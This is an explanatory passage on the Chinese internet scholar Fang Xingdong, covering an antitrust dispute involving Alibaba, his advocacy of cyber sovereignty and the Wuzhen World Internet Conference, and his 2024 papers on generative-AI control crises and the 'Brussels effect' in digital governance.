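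The complaint about forced choice was well founded. Chinese regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.75 billion in 2021, and JD.com won its own monopoly suit against Alibaba in December 2023 and was awarded 1 billion yuan, according to Insurance Journal's *JD.com Wins Anti-Monopoly Lawsuit Against Alibaba* (2023). Alibaba said it respected the decision. None of this shows who, if anyone, paid for Internet Lab's report, since a paid report can be accurate. But Internet Lab sold consulting to the industry whose competition it studied, and readers could judge its reports properly only if it named its clients. Fang's denial covered two contracts and did not address that wider problem.

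### Cyber sovereignty and Wuzhen

Fang supports cyber sovereignty, the position that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders. He presented much of the argument for it, without using the term, in his November 2020 column *方兴东:世界互联网大会开启新历史征程* ("The World Internet Conference begins a new historical journey").

He starts by claiming that technology is never truly neutral, because people are always behind it. When the internet was a technical system, engineers could look after it. By 2020 it had become the main force in daily life, and tools such as the health code, a phone pass that determined where a person could go, had made this plain during the pandemic. Rules for data, platforms and AI had therefore become central to how countries are governed and deal with one another. Fang writes that President Donald Trump's "America First" policy had shaken the technology supply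 chain and largely paralysed existing mechanisms for global internet governance. He wanted the World Internet Conference, which China has held in Wuzhen since 2014, to help write new global rules and stop being a noisy business show.

This argument had more evidence behind it than the 1999 fear of back doors in Windows. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data through American internet companies. Later American restrictions on sales to Chinese technology firms showed that Washington was willing to use China's dependence against it.

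The main objection to cyber sovereignty is that it protects states but not their citizens. Chinese officials, not a foreign power, closed blog hosts and had Li Datong's letter deleted, and under cyber sovereignty such acts are no concern of other countries. If technology always serves the people behind it, that is as true of a Chinese health code as of an American operating system. Fang had seen this first-hand at Bokee.

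Every government regulates the internet at home, as supporters point out, and European governments do so extensively. But a European who objects to a rule can challenge it in an independent court and in newspapers the state does not control. Fang's argument about American power gives Chinese users no comparable protection against their own government.

Fang is also connected with Wuzhen through the Wuzhen Digital Civilization Institute (乌镇数字文明研究院), one of three affiliations on a 2024 paper by Fang, Zhong Xiangming and Xie Yongqi. The journal listing does not match authors with institutions, so it does not establish that Fang holds a post at the institute. The listing gives the institute's address as Jiaxing, the city that administers Wuzhen.

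The World Internet Conference became an international organisation in July 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. China Daily (2023) lists six initiators: the mobile industry body GSMA, two Chinese internet agencies, a research laboratory, Alibaba and Tencent. The institute was not among them, although it shares a place name with the conference. Fang hoped the conference would write the rules of the digital age, but two of its founders, Alibaba and Tencent, are among the platforms that most need regulating.

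### Artificial intelligence

Fang applied these ideas to AI in two papers from 2024. Both appeared in 传媒观察 ("Media Observer"), a journal of the Xinhua Daily newspaper group, which belongs to the Communist Party in Jiangsu province.

In *Sora与新控制危机* ("Sora and the New Control Crisis", 2024), Fang, Zhong and Song Keyang argued that systems such as ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, had brought AI-generated content into the mainstream and would set off a new "control crisis", followed by a "control revolution". The terms recall the American sociologist James Beniger, who argued in 1986 that railways and factories had grown beyond people's ability to coordinate them, until bureaucracy, the telegraph and eventually computers restored control. Fang and his co-authors applied the idea to communication and asked who holds the dominant power over it.

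They sorted the risks of generative AI into four classes, from mild to severe: behavioural, functional, structural and 颠覆性 dysfunction. 颠覆性 means "subversive" or "disruptive" and can describe the fall of a government or the ruin of an industry. The paper's English abstract uses "extinction-level dysfunction" for this class. English readers may therefore conclude that Fang counts human extinction among the risks of AI, but the Chinese word does not mean extinction.

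Fang and his colleagues see the core of the danger as people's failure to cooperate and manage themselves when technology connects them so closely. They conclude that building an effective system of global governance should come before everything else. This fits risks that cross borders, such as a flood of fabricated video during an international crisis. It fits less well when the problem is the AI itself. Making a powerful AI system do what its developers intend is a technical problem as well as a political one, and governments could cooperate perfectly and still not know how to solve it.

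The paper with Xie, *"布鲁塞尔效应"与中国数字治理的制度创新* ("The 'Brussels Effect' and Institutional Innovation of Digital Governance in China"), discusses the tendency of European Union rules to spread abroad because companies that want to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The three authors advise China to learn from Europe's institutions as it once learned from American technology. They expect this to help China withstand what they call the US technology war, and to keep global governance from splitting into rival blocs.

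This is more conciliatory and practical than the 2020 column. China also has a market that foreign companies are reluctant to lose. But European rules spread abroad partly because people elsewhere want the same protection, for example over their personal data. Rules that make a chatbot avoid subjects the Communist Party finds sensitive lack that appeal, and companies have good reason to apply them only inside China.

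Those rules also have causes other than the technology war. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind the United States, about ideology and about the security of the regime. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home. Zeng describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's progress as a threat, whereas Fang blamed Washington in his column.

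Fang's two main positions, support for global AI governance and for cyber sovereignty, are difficult to combine. Global governance would work only if governments accepted some outside limits on how they use AI at home, and cyber sovereignty gives each of them a reason to refuse.
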